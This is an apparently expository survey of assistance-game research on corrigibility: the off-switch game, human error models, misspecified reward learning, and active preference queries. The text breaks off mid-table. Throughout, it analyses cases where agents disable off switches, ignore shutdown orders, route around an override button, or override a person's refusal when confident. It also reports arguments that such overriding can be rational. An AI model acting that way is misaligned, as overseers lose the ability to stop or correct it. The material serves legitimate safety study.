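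The game's definition doesn't include a model of the human, but solving the game requires one. Suppose the garage owner's button only lights a lamp, and so serves only as a signal. In one optimal pair of policies, she presses it for boxes she wants kept, and the robot keeps those. In another, she presses it for boxes she wants gone, and the robot discards those. Both pairs work perfectly, so the robot cannot calculate which policy she is following. The tie between the reliable and the contrary owner has become a tie between two solutions of the game, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left how players choose between such solutions to later work.

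Pressing a real stop button also stops the robot, which favours the button's ordinary meaning, just as the blocks' effect on the structure did in Lazarski and Fisac's example. But the robot can rely on this only if the owner understands what it is doing and acts accordingly. Lazarski and Fisac themselves say that their two players settle on a meaning by both thinking about how a person would act alone, which requires a model of human behaviour.

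The designers could instead tell the owner what the button means. If they ask her to press it when she wants a box kept, and she does, their human model is right because she is following their instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it concerns an agent that only watches, and an agreement gives the robot information it couldn't get by watching. A shared convention can take the place of a human model when the owner is deliberately signaling about things she understands.

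It can't do so for mistakes, such as pressing because she thinks an unwanted box is coming back in. The robot still needs a model of the human for those. Training her may reduce such mistakes, but Hadfield-Menell stressed to Filan that designers can't choose a person's policy for her, and that biology and upbringing limit how much she can convey about what she wants.

The convention must also have a signal for each thing she might want. Pressing or not pressing a button can distinguish only two wishes. Sequences of presses can distinguish more, but she has to learn what each sequence means. She also has to know what she wants, whereas the people who built houses with AssistanceZero could check their goal against a blueprint.

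## Why would an agent unsure of human values let itself be corrected?

A person can correct an agent only as long as it doesn't stop her. Soares and colleagues argued that an agent with a fixed goal will by default resist shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) showed that an agent can have an incentive to allow shutdown if it aims to get a person what she wants and is unsure what that is.

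### The game and its main theorem

The off-switch game is an assistance game with one decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch, which earns U
- switch itself off, which earns 0
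- propose the action and wait, after which she either allows it, earning U, or switches the robot off, earning 0

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. Waiting earns E[π(U) · U] on average. If the robot decides alone, it will act when it expects U to be positive and switch itself off otherwise, so it earns max(E[U], 0). The incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

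Suppose the person is rational, meaning that she allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it if U is negative. Waiting then earns U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(U, 0). The proof that Δ is never negative takes two steps:

1. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U, so its average is at least E[U].
2. It is also never below 0, so its average is at least 0.

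Waiting therefore does at least as well as acting or switching off, and it does strictly better than both if the robot thinks the action could be either harmful or beneficial. This holds even for a robot that is 99% sure the action is good, because the human will stop the action only if it isn't.

### Two hotels

A robot's incentive to let a human correct it depends on how much harm it thinks she might prevent. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell in which an AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, and otherwise they get 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 =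 18. It is worth 8 more than booking without asking because her refusal prevents a 40% chance of losing an average of 20.

Neth then makes Rob more confident, with a belief that runs from −10 to 90.

| Rob's belief about the hotel's value | Booking without asking | Asking | Incentive to ask (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 | 0.5 |

Rob should still ask, but asking is only slightly better than booking. If the time and attention Alice needs to answer are worth more than 0.5, Rob should book instead. The theorem assumes that answering takes no time or attention, which Freedman and Gleave (2022) consider unrealistic in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. They describe a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up each mug and rinses each plate. The robot would never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically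 useless.

Freedman and Gleave also show that a robot can have reason to ignore a shutdown order when the game has more than one round. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the harmful one, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the proposal was bad, but shutting down would also give up 99 rounds in which it might find something better, so its best policy is to stay on and propose the other action. Their remedy is to let the person answer "wait" as well. The person can then reject one proposal without ending the game, and the robot can take an order to shut down to mean that nothing else is worth trying.

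### When people give the wrong answer

Alice may also say no to a hotel she would like, or yes to one she wouldn't. She might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. Neth supposes that her answer is misleading with probability ε, whatever the hotel is worth. In his version of the example, asking is now worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40, the value of booking without asking, once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. With Russell's numbers, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so Rob should keep asking until ε reaches about 31%. For any error rate above zero, however small, a confident enough belief will make Rob book without asking.

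Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any belief about U and any error rates, including different ones for good and bad actions. Acting beats waiting when

P(good) · P(stop | good) · average gain > P(bad) · P(stop | bad) · average loss

The left side is the value lost when she mistakenly stops the robot, and the right side is the harm prevented when she rightly stops it. Her approvals don't appear, because an action she approves has the same result as one the robot takes without asking. If she approves everything, the robot has no reason to bypass her, but she also doesn't prevent any harm.

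Neth's Alice is as likely to turn down a wonderful hotel as a mediocre one. The noisy chooser makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. She allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this model with a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They found that uncertainty about U strengthens the robot's incentive to wait, while human error weakens it. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved exactly where the balance lies. Waiting is at least as good as the alternatives if and only if

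|μ| ≤ βσ² / 2

If the robot is twice as uncertain, it will therefore wait for someone whose β is a quarter as large. For a bell curve with the same mean and spread as Neth's belief, β must be at least 0.096 for the robot to wait. A person with a β of 0.096 would turn down a hotel worth 10 about 28% of the time, but one worth 40 only about 2%. So a robot can have good reason to wait for someone who makes many mistakes, if the mistakes are over small things.

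At the other extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has little judgement, so they think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

Designers can't guarantee deference by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions it could choose from.

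Telling the robot that people never make mistakes is also unsafe. It would then always wait, but Freedman and Gleave point out that if someone mistakenly approved a harmful plan, the robot would draw false conclusions about what that person wants. Neth doubts that anyone would give important work to an assistant that couldn't allow for people sending misleading signals. Such an assistant would do badly at the board game *Diplomacy*, for example, in which players negotiate and often deceive each other.

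### Hearing an answer and being bound by it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to one I. J. Good proved in 1967, that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average, provided that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Neth points out that waiting for Alice gives Rob information but also removes an option, because Rob can't book the hotel after she says no.

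Suppose she gives a misleading answer 2% of the time and Rob believes the hotel's value to her lies between −10 and 90. If Rob must obey her answer, asking is worth about 39.7. If Rob can hear her answer and then decide for itself, asking is worth 40, the same as booking without asking, because Rob will book whatever she says. After a refusal, Rob thinks there is an 84% chance that she would dislike the hotel. But she would lose only 5 on average if she disliked it and gain 45 if she liked it, so booking is still worth about 2.8. An agent can therefore be willing to listen to every correction but unwilling to obey it.

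Good's conditions may also fail. Neth notes that an agent designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes can prefer not to receive information because it might be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, and an advanced agent would probably realise that its own updating might go wrong. If it assigns any nonzero probability to such an error, it does better in some situations to refuse free information.

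If Alice's answers can be wrong, whether Rob asks her depends on its prior. If she errs 2% of the time, Rob will ask her if its prior ranges from −40 to 60, but not if it ranges from −10 to 90. Alice could dislike the hotel equally in both cases. Designers turned to this approach because they couldn't write down a correct reward function, and Neth argues that a correct prior over what people want is presumably just as hard to specify.

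That may overstate the difficulty, because the prior only has to give enough weight to possible harm, not be exactly right. If Rob's belief ran from −60 to 90, Rob would ask unless Alice erred more than about 31% of the time, though it would also ask many questions that a better-informed assistant wouldn't need to. But designers would have to get the balance right for every decision that matters, including ones they never thought of. More corrections can make up for a poor prior only if the agent keeps accepting them, and here a poor prior makes it stop. In Neth's example, also borrowed from Russell, an AI is confident in a plan to stop climate change and carries it out without asking, although the plan will permanently turn the sky orange.

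### Should a robot override a mistaken person?

One reply to Neth is that Rob is right to book. If Rob's beliefs are accurate, overriding Alice gives her more of what she wants on average, even though most of her refusals are sincere. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order in a series only if the person giving them is perfectly rational. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by using its own judgement, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

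Gleave takes a similar view in a comment on his paper with Freedman. He would rather have an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, as long as its uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that what it considers 90% likely turns out true about 90% of the time.

Neth accepts the reasoning for a robot with a reasonable prior, but the same calculation can lead a robot with a strange prior to override people who are right. The reply therefore holds where someone can check the robot's confidence independently, as engineers can by measuring how safely a car drives before they put a toddler in it. It is much weaker where the person's objection is the main sign that the robot is wrong, because a wrongly confident robot will explain the objection away. Errors in how designers set up the robot's model can have the same effect. Milli and colleagues themselves conclude that, for now, robots should err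 on the side of obedience.

### When the robot knows something she doesn't

So far, we have assumed that the person knows exactly what the action is worth to her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a robot may do best to bypass the person even if she makes no mistakes.

In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

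| Her system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. The human doesn't know which code she is approving, so she decides by the average payoff. On version 1.0 it is −1, so she says no. On version 2.0 it is +2, so she says yes. The two players then earn 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, they earn (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal plan.

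Her answers about legacy code are backwards. She stops it on version 1.0, where it works, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails. She is perfectly rational, but she is missing a fact that the assistant has, so for this code she behaves just like the contrary owner in the garage.

The assistant could fix this by telling her which code it has. She could then allow legacy code only on version 1.0 and modern code only on version 2.0. The average would rise to 2, and the assistant could safely leave every decision to her. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant loses nothing by always waiting for a rational person who knows everything it knows. If the assistant instead knows everything the person knows, it never needs to wait.

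Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant ask her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask if she can see only the first digit of her version number. If she can see the whole number, it should ask only half the time, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Better communication can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

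These plans all maximise the person's payoff, so it isn't obvious why she should mind. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff in the game may leave out some of what she cares about, so an assistant that bypasses her to maximise it could do harm. They also consider a person who infers nothing from the assistant's choice to ask. More information can leave such a person worse off, which could give the assistant a reason to withhold it.

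A robot's incentives can also change when it works alongside other robots. Agrawal and colleagues found that two robots that would each wait for approval alone may not wait when they are together. The problem doesn't arise if the value of their joint action is the sum of the values of their separate actions, but it can if one action makes the other more or less useful.

### Where the game assumes what a press means

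In all these games, the designers supply the robot's human model, π(U). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this part of their model crucial. If the robot treated the off switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching itself off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise notes that the robot must be uncertain about its objective and also see people's interventions as reasonably rational signals of what they want.

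In Russell's hotel example, booking without asking is worth 10, while the value of asking depends on what Rob assumes about Alice.

| Rob's assumption | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| She approves the hotels she would like | 18 |
| She answers at random | 5 |
| She approves the hotels she would dislike | −8 |
| She is equally likely to be reliable or contrary | 5 |

Rob is equally unsure about the hotel in every row, but the top row is the only one where it has a reason to ask. Asking is worthwhile only if Rob is at least 69% sure that she is reliable. Rob has an incentive to accept correction because it is unsure what she wants, but it loses that incentive if it is also too unsure what her answers mean. If designers leave both questions for the robot to work out, it might not ask at all.

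Repeating the game won't necessarily settle what her answers mean either, because Rob can face the same tie as the robot with the box. The theorem explains why a robot that already understands corrections would allow them, but not how it could come to understand them.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that this understanding may not be much to ask. A dog may want to eat something it found in the street but still drop it when its owner tells it to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, then take the request as a sign that carrying on could be disastrous. The paper puts the burden of proof on those who think advanced agents would be badly confused about what people want, or largely indifferent to it, even when people state it emphatically. That is reasonable, but whether a particular agent would be confused or indifferent depends on what it has already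 learned, which the off-switch game takes for granted.

A designer who only wants a working off switch could try to build an agent without a model of the human. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for agents that have no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time. Such agents wouldn't need to be uncertain about their objective to accept shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that they give up too much. In a simple coin-collecting game, they choose at random between playing for a shorter and a longer time, no matter how many more coins the longer game offers. The proposal also doesn't require the agent to learn anything from someone wanting it to stop.

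## What happens when the agent's model of its corrector is wrong?

Most arguments for deference assume that the designers made no mistakes in the robot's model. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked out what can happen when they do.

### A sign error

In Carey's game, a person recommends an action at each step and the agent decides whether to take it. The agent can choose a safe route, worth 1, or a risky route, worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50. An agent with the right formula can work out θ from her recommendation and take the better route.

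One agent in ten has a sign error, and its formula for the risky route is 2 + 52θ. This makes the risky route worth 2 or 54, depending on θ, and both are more than the safe route is worth. If the person correcting it orders the safe route, no value of θ explains the order. Carey's agents assume that people occasionally slip and choose at random, so the faulty agent treats the order as a slip and takes the risky route. Adding a shutdown button to that route makes no difference if the agent can decide whether to obey it.

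These are the best results the person can get, whatever she orders:

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Working agent (90%) | 2 | 1 |
| Faulty agent (10%) | 2 | −50 |

The bottom right-hand case comes up 5% of the time and lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other three cases together add only 1.45, so the average loss is at least 1.05.

Carey then gives the agent a built-in override that makes it shut down whenever the human tells it to. The human can now order the safe route every time and shut down any agent that takes the risky one. She gets 1 from each working agent and 0 from each faulty one, for an average of 0.9. She could get 1.45 by allowing the risky route when θ is 0.

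The numbers are invented, and if the possible loss were below 29, the game would be worth playing even without an override. A sign error is also a crude mistake that testing might catch, though Carey argues that a wrong prior or discount rate could cause similar trouble. The example matters because more corrections wouldn't help, since they can change only the agent's belief about θ, and no belief about θ would make the faulty agent stop.

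An override also works only if the agent can't avoid it. Carey adds a path to the risky outcome that bypasses the button. The faulty agent knows that if it passes the button, the person can make it shut down, so it takes the other path, which brings back the loss of 50. A large reward for shutting down makes the working agents shut down too, so the person gains nothing. Carey also tries giving the agent a reward for shutting down equal to what it expected from carrying on. This works if the detour leaves the agent worse off, but not if it brings even a small gain, for instance because the agent can reuse the button's parts. Carey concludes that the override should be a small module that engineers can check separately, in an agent with no incentive to disable it, but doesn't construct such an agent.

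### Leaving out something the person cares about

Designers are more likely to forget a feature than to reverse a sign. Milli and colleagues simulated a robot whose owner orders it to take one of ten actions in each round. Every action has ten features with random values, and θ is a random list of ten weights. The owner is a noisy chooser with a β of ½. The robot computes the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ, which is the θ that would make all her orders so far most likely. It then takes the action that scores best on that estimate, even if she ordered a different one.

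When its model included the right features, the robot soon outperformed one that obeyed blindly. When some features were missing, it obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than the blindly obedient robot. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than with the right ones but still eventually performed as well as possible.

Missing features reduce obedience because the robot follows an order only if some weights θ make the ordered action best. Suppose a robot can carry a mug at 20, 40 or 60 cm, and its only feature is height. Its owner orders 40 cm so that the mug will clear a vase without going too high. A negative weight on height makes 20 cm best, and a positive weight makes 60 cm best. No weight makes 40 cm better than both, so the robot will never have a reason to prefer the path she ordered. With a feature for distance from the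 vase, the robot could make sense of the order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

A wrong β did no harm to this robot. The noisy-chooser formula contains only the product of β and the option's value, so a robot that assumes twice the true β will estimate weights half as large. Weights of 1 and −2 rank the actions in the same order as weights of 2 and −4, so the robot acts the same way. A wrong β can harm a robot that uses Bayes' rule with a prior, because β determines how far the orders outweigh the prior. In the earlier stop-button example, one press could leave the belief about mud at 20% or raise it to 99%, depending on β. The robot that is optimal when its model is right can therefore be more sensitive to a mistake in the model than a simpler robot.

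### Which errors leave the learned reward usable?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly which errors in the standard models of human behaviour still let a robot learn a good enough reward function. Skalse and Abate assume the robot has watched a person long enough to know how often she takes each action in each situation. The robot then chooses a reward function that would produce that behaviour if its model of her were right. They check whether the learned reward function has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it also ranks all other policies in the same order. The full ranking matters if the robot can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

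| Robot's assumption about the person | When it learns the best policies | When it learns the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy chooser | She takes the best action most often in every situation | She is a noisy chooser, even if the assumed β is wrong |
| Perfect planner | The assumption is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |

The noisy-chooser model therefore tolerates any pattern of mistakes, provided that the best action is the person's most frequent choice in every situation. The contrary garage owner does not meet this condition because she usually does the opposite of what would serve her. Neither does anyone with a bias strong enough to make a mistake her usual choice, such as the student who starts every paper too late.

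Under either model, if the robot is wrong about the discount rate or about how actions change the world, the reward function it learns may not even have the right best policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a slight error of this kind can produce a very wrong reward function, though their earlier paper had presumed it would produce only a slightly wrong one. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. At ½, the rankings are nearly unrelated. Any error in the discount rate, however small, can leave the learned reward function about ½ away from the true one.

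Because of reward shaping, even a tiny error in the discount can have a large effect. Suppose someone adds a bonus of 900 to a reward function for entering a room, and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the two cancel out, so they don't affect behaviour and the robot can't detect them. With a discount of 0.89, going through the room gains 900 − 890 = 10, which may be enough to change the best policy. This gain grows in proportion to the bonus and penalty, which can be arbitrarily large.

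For errors about how actions change the world, Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery floor. A person who sets off to the right ends up going straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. The other directions work the same way. Here are two reward functions that fit their example:

| Actual movement | Reward function A | Reward function B |
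|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under B, setting off to the right is worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 on average, the same as under A. Setting off to the left is worth −1 under both, and up or down is worth 0, so she behaves the same way on the slippery floor whichever reward function is hers. On a dry floor, where nobody slides diagonally, going right is best under A and going left is best under B. A robot that mistakes the slippery floor for a dry one will conclude that she likes moving straight right. If her reward function is B, taking her right across a dry floor gives her the lowest reward of any direction.

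Hardly anyone has tastes like B, and these theorems are about the worst case. Skalse and Abate accept that designers might avoid such errors by excluding strange reward functions from the set the robot considers. But the set must still contain the true reward function, and the robot that knew only about height is an example of what can happen when it doesn't.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward function, but their conclusion is more hopeful. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward function is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so improving the model is worthwhile. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that one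 of these assumptions is hard to interpret and that another is usually false, namely that a single reward function fits the data best. They also object to Hong and colleagues' measure of error, which counts a reward function and its exact opposite as close together if all their values are small.

Simulations suggest that ordinary errors matter too. *Human irrationality* compared robots that knew how a simulated person was irrational with robots that assumed the person's choices were noisy. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a poor reward nearby because she can't see a better one further away. A robot that assumes she can see both will conclude that the nearby reward is not much worse.

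Discounting is a likely source of such errors in practice. Skalse and Abate note that estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, and that most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes a constant rate, though behavioural research suggests the rate isn't constant. They don't expect anyone to build an error-free model of a human, except perhaps for very narrow tasks.

### Can a robot notice that its model is wrong?

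Milli and colleagues propose a trial period to test for missing features. The robot obeys all of its first ten orders. For each one, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed given that estimate. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features would nearly always have obeyed, because some θ can usually explain a single order. If the robot would have disobeyed too often, it is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying every order after the trial ends.

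In the simulations, this robot performed better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test depends on how a maximum-likelihood robot responds to its first order, and Milli and colleagues don't know of an equally simple test for a robot that uses a prior.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot check each correction separately. The mug-carrying arm that learned from pushes had a fixed β of 1. In the new version, the arm estimates β from each push. It calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares this with the actual push:

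estimated β = k / (2λ × (effort of actual push − effort of gentlest push))

Here k is the number of independent directions in which the person can push, λ is how much she is assumed to mind effort, and effort is the square of the push's strength. As an invented example, let k be 7, λ be 1 and the effort of her actual push be 10. If the arm's model includes height and she pushes almost straight down, the gentlest push that lowers the cup just as much might take an effort of 9, which gives an estimated β of 3.5. If she instead twists the cup upright and happens to lower it slightly, a push with an effort of 2 might have lowered it just as much. The estimate of β is then 0.44, which suggests she wasn't trying to change the height.

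The arm converts this estimate into a probability that the correction concerns a feature it knows about. Bobu and colleagues worked out the conversion from the corrections of 12 people whom they had told what to correct. The arm then learns less from corrections that it probably can't explain. In slightly simplified form, the rule for changing each weight becomes

new weight = old weight + α × p × (feature total on corrected path − feature total on planned path)

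where p is that probability. In the earlier example, one push changed the weight on height from 0 to −0.2. If p is 0.1, the same push changes it only to −0.02.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with another 12 people, who corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the arm had the relevant feature, estimating β made no significant difference to how close the arm came to the desired path. When the feature was missing, the arm that estimated β came significantly closer than the one with a fixed β. Participants also reported that it made fewer unwanted changes to other parts of the task, although they didn't think it understood them any better. That makes sense, because a lower β only stops the arm from learning something false, without teaching it that cups should be upright.

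### What should a robot do with a correction it can't explain?

Milli and colleagues' robot obeys orders it can't explain. Bobu and colleagues' robot arm treats a push it can't explain as noise and largely keeps to its earlier plan. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask instead, but one helping someone nearby might dismiss the correction.

A robot can reasonably dismiss a stray push on its arm, but dismissing an order to shut down is dangerous. Carey's faulty agent also dismissed an order it couldn't explain, and that order was the only evidence of its sign error. Estimating β could even make a robot less willing to accept correction. In the off-switch game, a robot waits for a noisy human's decision only if her β is high enough. If her last correction made no sense to the robot and it lowers its estimate of β as a result, it has less reason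 to let her stop it next time.

A low estimate of β can mean that the person is unreliable or that the robot is missing an objective. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wrong human model from an incomplete set of objectives. A designer could represent these two problems with separate numbers, but would still need evidence about which number to change.

### Errors that fit the evidence

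These tests look for corrections that the robot's model explains badly. A model that explains them well will pass, even if it misreads them.

Bobu and colleagues found that a robot can confidently infer the wrong objective when people demonstrate a task by moving its arm. They asked 12 people to guide the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot's model included speed, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but not distance from people. From one starting position, the robot's confidence in every objective was low, as it should have been. From another, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from such a path, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. If someone then moved the laptop, the robot might well carry the cup close to the person to keep it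 away from the laptop.

The method can also raise a false alarm. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's formula scored lowering it immediately higher, so single demonstrations often left the robot unsure what they wanted, even though it had the right feature. It reached the right answer when all 12 demonstrations were combined.

Carey gives a more extreme example of an error that goes unnoticed. At each step, a person chooses the better of two actions, but the agent's software mistakenly records both as the same action. During a trial period, the agent predicts her choices with perfect accuracy because every choice is recorded as the same action. After the trial, it acts for itself and takes the worse action every time. If the better action is shutting down, the agent will ignore every order to shut down, even though its records show that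 it predicted her choices perfectly.

More varied evidence could correct the mistake about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues point out that the more a robot sees, and the more the situations differ, the less likely it is that a wrong objective will fit all the evidence. Moving the laptop to the other side of the table would probably be enough. But more varied evidence wouldn't help Carey's agent, which would record the two actions as one in any situation. It also wouldn't help a garage robot that had wrongly settled on the contrary model, because that model can fit everything the owner does, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies.

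## Can the agent escape by choosing its own questions?

A robot that can't tell whether its owner is protecting herself or her laptop could move the laptop and see what she does, or ask her. This is active value learning, in which an agent chooses the questions it asks or the situations it shows people instead of waiting for someone to correct it.

### What is a question worth?

Answering takes a person time, so the agent has to judge whether a question is worth asking:

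value of asking = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now − cost of asking

Suppose the garage robot finds a bundle of old letters. Discarding them is worth +10 if the owner wants them gone and −30 if she doesn't, and the robot thinks these are equally likely. Keeping them is worth 0, and asking subtracts 1. If the robot doesn't ask, discarding the letters is worth −10 on average, so it keeps them and gets 0. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it will discard the letters half the time, gaining 10, and keep them otherwise, for an average of 5 before subtracting the 1 for asking. Asking is therefore worth 5 − 0 − 1 = 4.

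Now suppose that 20% of her answers are wrong. When she says to discard the letters, there is an 80% chance she wants them gone, so discarding them is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. She says this half the time, so asking is worth 1 − 0 − 1 = 0.

The robot has to calculate this before it hears the answer, so the result depends on its model of the owner. Below are the results under different models when the owner is in fact always truthful.

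| Robot's assumption about her answers | Value of asking, by the robot's calculation | Actual average result of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 0 | 4 |
| Equally likely to be always true or always false | −1 | −1 |
| Always false | 4 | −16 |

The robot in the bottom row has as much reason to ask as the one in the top row, but it throws the letters away exactly when she tells it to keep them. The robot in the third row has no reason to ask, like Rob with the hotel.

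### Choosing comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to demonstrate the right behaviour or give it a score. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), a program learns how people want a car to drive by showing them pairs of short simulated drives and asking which they prefer. It scores each drive by a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from the edge of the road. After each answer, the program lowers the probability of every set of weights that would have favoured the other drive, but doesn't rule those weights out, because people make mistakes. It then constructs the pair of drives whose answer is expected to remove the most probability.

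In simulations, the program approached the true weights faster than one that didn't choose its questions for how informative they would be. Real people also liked the driving it produced, but most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study didn't show that the method could detect individual tastes. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) gives some evidence that such methods can. Ten people each answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about a robot that tosses objects into baskets. The preferences learned from their answers fell into two groups for driving and four for tossing.

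In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in the rule that Sadigh and colleagues had used. The rule favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, and nothing is harder to predict than a choice between two identical drives. They proved that this useless question gets the highest possible score. They concluded that the rule had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually got stuck on a more useful one.

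Questions that are nearly useless can also score well. Suppose a robot that clears plates thinks its user's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. The rule would have it ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which splits the possibilities in half but which she can't answer reliably. Bıyık and colleagues instead chose questions by information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about her answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew θ

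The second term is large when the person herself would find it hard to choose. Suppose she loses one unit of value for each metre per second away from her ideal speed, and β is 1. The robot can't predict her answer to either "4.9 or 5.1?" or "2 or 8?", so the first term is one bit for both. But "4.9 or 5.1?" would yield about 0.007 bits and "2 or 8?" about 0.76, because most people would have a clear preference between 2 and 8.

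In user studies with two simulated tasks and a real robot, people found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer. In both simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a robot using their method should stop asking when no remaining question offers enough information to justify the burden of asking it. However, information isn't always useful. If discarding the letters were worth +10 in one case and +2 in the other, a truthful answer would still provide one bit, but the robot would discard them either way. Both terms of the formula come from the human model, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as that model.

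### Choosing situations

Sometimes the most informative question is about options that nobody would choose. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a traveller who would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts her booking assistant's reward function until it picks the best flight on a list, a $7 nonstop. The function now penalises price and stopovers, but she has forgotten overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picked one. The assistant will therefore book an overnight flight whenever one is the cheapest nonstop.

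An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats the function she wrote as evidence of what she wants, but that function shows only that the $7 flight was the best on that list. Mindermann and colleagues would have the assistant ask her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would book a $6 flight and the other an $8 daytime flight, neither of which she would ever choose from the full list. When she picks the second function, the assistant learns that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight.

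In the simulations, an assistant that asked as few as five small, randomly chosen questions did better in new situations than one that learned only from the user's overall favourite. Choosing the questions for information gain improved the results further. But the users were simulated, and the assistant assumed exactly the right β for them.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers an agent that can set a person any task it likes. Her reward in each task has two parts. One part, θ, is the same in every task and includes things like courtesy to pedestrians. The other is specific to the task and known to the agent. In each state, she can stay or move to a reference state worth 0, and the agent can add a bonus for staying. If she stays, θ for that state plus the bonus must be at least 0. Suppose θ for some state is −0.3, and the agent knows only that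 it lies between −1 and 1.

| Bonus for staying | What she does | What the agent concludes about θ |
|---|---|---|
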